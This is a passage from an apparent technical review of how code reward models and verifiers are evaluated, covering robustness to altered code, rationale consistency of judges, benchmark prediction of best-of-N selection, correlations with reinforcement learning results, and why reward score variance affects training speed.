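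Venkatkrishna and colleagues report accuracy on both ordinary and altered code for their own generative verifiers, which pick one program from a short list. The best version with 14 billion parameters, trained to reason at length, fell from 88.0% on ordinary code to 83.7% on altered code. A version of the same size without long reasoning fell from 63.5% to 54.2%. At 7 billion parameters, the reasoning version lost 9.8 points and the other lost 5.5, but the reasoning version remained more accurate.

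### Correct verdicts with poor reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (February 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues measured whether generative judges, which write out their reasons, prefer the right answer for the reasons that people gave. They used preference data with written human explanations, 250 examples each from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. Each judge listed five reasons for its verdict. Another language model matched these one to one with the human points, so that a single vague reason couldn't count several times. "Rationale consistency" is the average share of human points that the judge also made.

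OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user asks for advertisements for a game called "Tips", with a limit of 100 characters. Both judges chose the second answer, as the human expert did. The expert explained that the first answer leaves out the game's name and exceeds the limit. o3 gave both reasons. o3-mini gave neither, and its reasons were the second answer's emoji, clear labels, and statement that its advertisements are under 100 characters.

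Wang and colleagues then trained a judge with a reward that multiplies a score for the correct verdict by a score for matching the human reasons. The judge scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, respectively 3 and 7 points above a judge trained on verdicts alone. Using it as the reward model in reinforcement learning improved the trained model's creative writing results on Arena Hard v2, a chat benchmark, by 7%.

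They argue that accurate reward models fail in training because the models rely on shortcuts that stop working on new answers. The experiment only partly supports this. The judge trained on reasons was also more accurate, which could explain its better training results. The experiment also used creative writing, which is far from mathematics and code. A scalar model gives no reasons to inspect, so the nearest equivalent is to change something irrelevant in the answer and see whether the score moves, as the tests with altered code do.

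### Which benchmarks predict best-of-16 results

Venkatkrishna and colleagues checked how well several benchmarks predict results in selection. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model wrote 16 programs for each of 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, and 21 verifiers each picked one program per problem. Random picks solved 15.6% of the problems. Picks made using the tests solved 26.2%, the most any verifier could reach. The verifiers' picks solved between 16.6% and 24.8%.

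With so little room between them, many verifiers were indistinguishable. The researchers therefore used McNemar's test, which looks at the problems where exactly one of two verifiers picked a correct program. It found 37 comparisons in which one verifier was better at the usual 5% significance level, and 25 at the stricter 1% level. They then counted how many of these each benchmark had in the right order:

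| Benchmark score | Of 37 | Of 25 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Themis, functional correctness | 26 | 17 |
| Themis, all five qualities | 29 | 20 |
| RM-Bench, code | 33 | 24 |
| RM-Bench, all tasks | 34 | 24 |
| *Aletheia*, picking the correct program | 35 | 25 |
| *Aletheia*, ranking the whole list | 37 | 25 |

Pairwise accuracy predicted selection well when the pairs resembled the task. RM-Bench, like best-of-N, compares programs by the same language model. The Themis benchmark, which is mostly human code and its repairs, did worst on correctness, the quality that matters here. Even so, its correctness score ranked the 14-billion-parameter verifiers in nearly the same order as their best-of-16 results (rank correlation 0.98). Among the 1.5-billion-parameter verifiers the correlation was −0.14, but these smallest verifiers were also the hardest to tell apart.

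These results are limited evidence about Bradley-Terry models because all 21 verifiers were generative. The verifiers had also all trained on contest problems, which favours *Aletheia*'s own measures. The 37 comparisons reuse the same verifiers many times, so the difference between 26 and 33 is less certain than it looks.

The best-of-N test of NormBT, the method that gives close pairs more weight, provides little evidence about correctness. Xie and colleagues had another reward model judge the selected answers instead of checking them against tests or known solutions. The judge was probably the 7-billion-parameter Unified-Feedback model, which did little better than chance on RM-Bench's code problems. A win in this test means that a second reward model rated the selected answers higher, and the two models may share biases.

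### Correlations with reinforcement learning

There is less evidence on training, because each data point requires training a language model. Liu and colleagues compared the RM-Bench scores of four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series with the performance of language models trained using them. Each reward model had learned from 60,000 pairs from a different preference dataset and was used to train one language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Liu and colleagues tested the four language models on mathematics and reasoning, on code, and on safety.

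RM-Bench accuracy had a correlation of 0.55 with these results (p = 0.07), and RewardBench accuracy had a correlation of 0.21 (p = 0.51). Both p-values are consistent with 12 data points, presumably from four trained models on three kinds of task. With 12 independent points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.4 to 0.7 for RewardBench. These ranges overlap too much to show which benchmark predicts training results better. Four trained models also provide less information than 12 independent points would.

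The code part of the correlation is especially fragile. For code, Liu and colleagues used accuracy at equal style, on which two of their four reward models did no better than guessing. They then rescaled the scores by their standard deviation, which can turn a tiny difference between such models into a large one. They used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety, so the result also depends on choosing a different measure for each subject.

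RM-Bench's code prompts and HumanEval+, one of the tests for the trained models, are built from the same original problems. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) warn in *RewardBench 2* that such overlap can contaminate a claimed correlation. About 70% of their prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users.

Larger studies found closer links between accuracy and results. According to Paul and colleagues, PPE found a strong correlation between a reward model's accuracy on preferences and performance after training. Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models, some of which they trained themselves, and found that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with best-of-N results. They call the benchmark only a helpful signal for PPO, where results were significantly worse when the reward model and the model being trained did not descend from the same base model. It is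 therefore not safe to choose a reward model for reinforcement learning by its score alone. RewardBench 2 has no code category, so it is unknown how far these findings apply to code.

Even a successful training run is weaker evidence of the reward model's quality than it seems. Venkatkrishna and colleagues point out that the outcome also depends on the language model's existing abilities and on the training algorithm, and that some models improve even with random rewards. Zhu and colleagues used CodeScaler to train a model on code, but testing whether pairwise accuracy predicts the outcome would take several reward models with different accuracies, each used to train the same language model on the same problems.

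### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, while reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap. In a 2025 paper on what makes a reward model a good teacher, Razin and colleagues showed that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model very slowly if its scores have low variance across the answers that the language model tends to write.

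A two-answer example shows why. Suppose the language model writes a correct solution with probability $p$ and a wrong one otherwise, and the correct one scores higher by $d$. Let $J$ be the average score and $\theta$ the log odds of writing the correct solution. Then

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,d, \qquad \text{variance of the scores} = p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

With $p = 0.5$, a gap of 2 gives a gradient of 0.5, and a gap of 0.02 gives 0.005. Pairwise accuracy is 100% in both cases, but training is a hundred times slower with the second reward model. Training can also be faster with a less accurate model. If a model ranks 80% of problems correctly with a gap of 2 and 20% wrongly with the same gap, its average gradient still points towards correct solutions and has a size of 0.3, sixty times that of the perfectly accurate model with a gap of 0.02.

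Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original language model, so the size of the reward gap $d$ affects the final result as well as the speed of training. With penalty strength $\beta$, training can multiply the model's odds of writing the correct solution by at most $e^{d/\beta}$. If $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.02 raises a 50% chance to only 55%, however long training lasts, while a gap of 2 makes the correct solution almost certain.

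The variance in a reward model's scores depends on which language model wrote the answers. The reward model may give one language model's answers very different scores and another's nearly the same score, so no reward model is best for training every language model. This may partly explain why lineage mattered in Malik and colleagues' experiments, though a difference in lineage could also do harm in other ways.

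If all the score gaps are too small by the same proportion, the developer can easily enlarge them by multiplying the scores by 100 or by using GRPO, which rescales scores within each group of answers. But both methods also enlarge score differences that come from length and style, which on code is a more serious problem than the small gaps.

FsfairX ranks 54% of pairs correctly on RM-Bench's code. If a reward model with that accuracy gives correct and wrong programs scores that follow normal distributions with equal spread, the average correct program scores 0.14 standard deviations above the average wrong one. When half of a large group of programs are correct, the average GRPO advantage is then 0.14 higher for correct programs than for wrong ones. With a reward from tests, the gap is 2, about fourteen times as large. Nearly all the variation in the reward model's scores comes from things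 other than correctness, and training reinforces those too. At 90% pairwise accuracy, the same calculation gives a gap of 1.34, two thirds of the gap with tests.

So high variance isn't enough, because it has to come from correctness. RewardBench 2 includes a small test of this, with 102 questions that have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A similar test for code would include several working programs in different styles for each problem, along with programs that contain natural errors. A reward model would pass only if a bug lowered the reward more than a change of style did.
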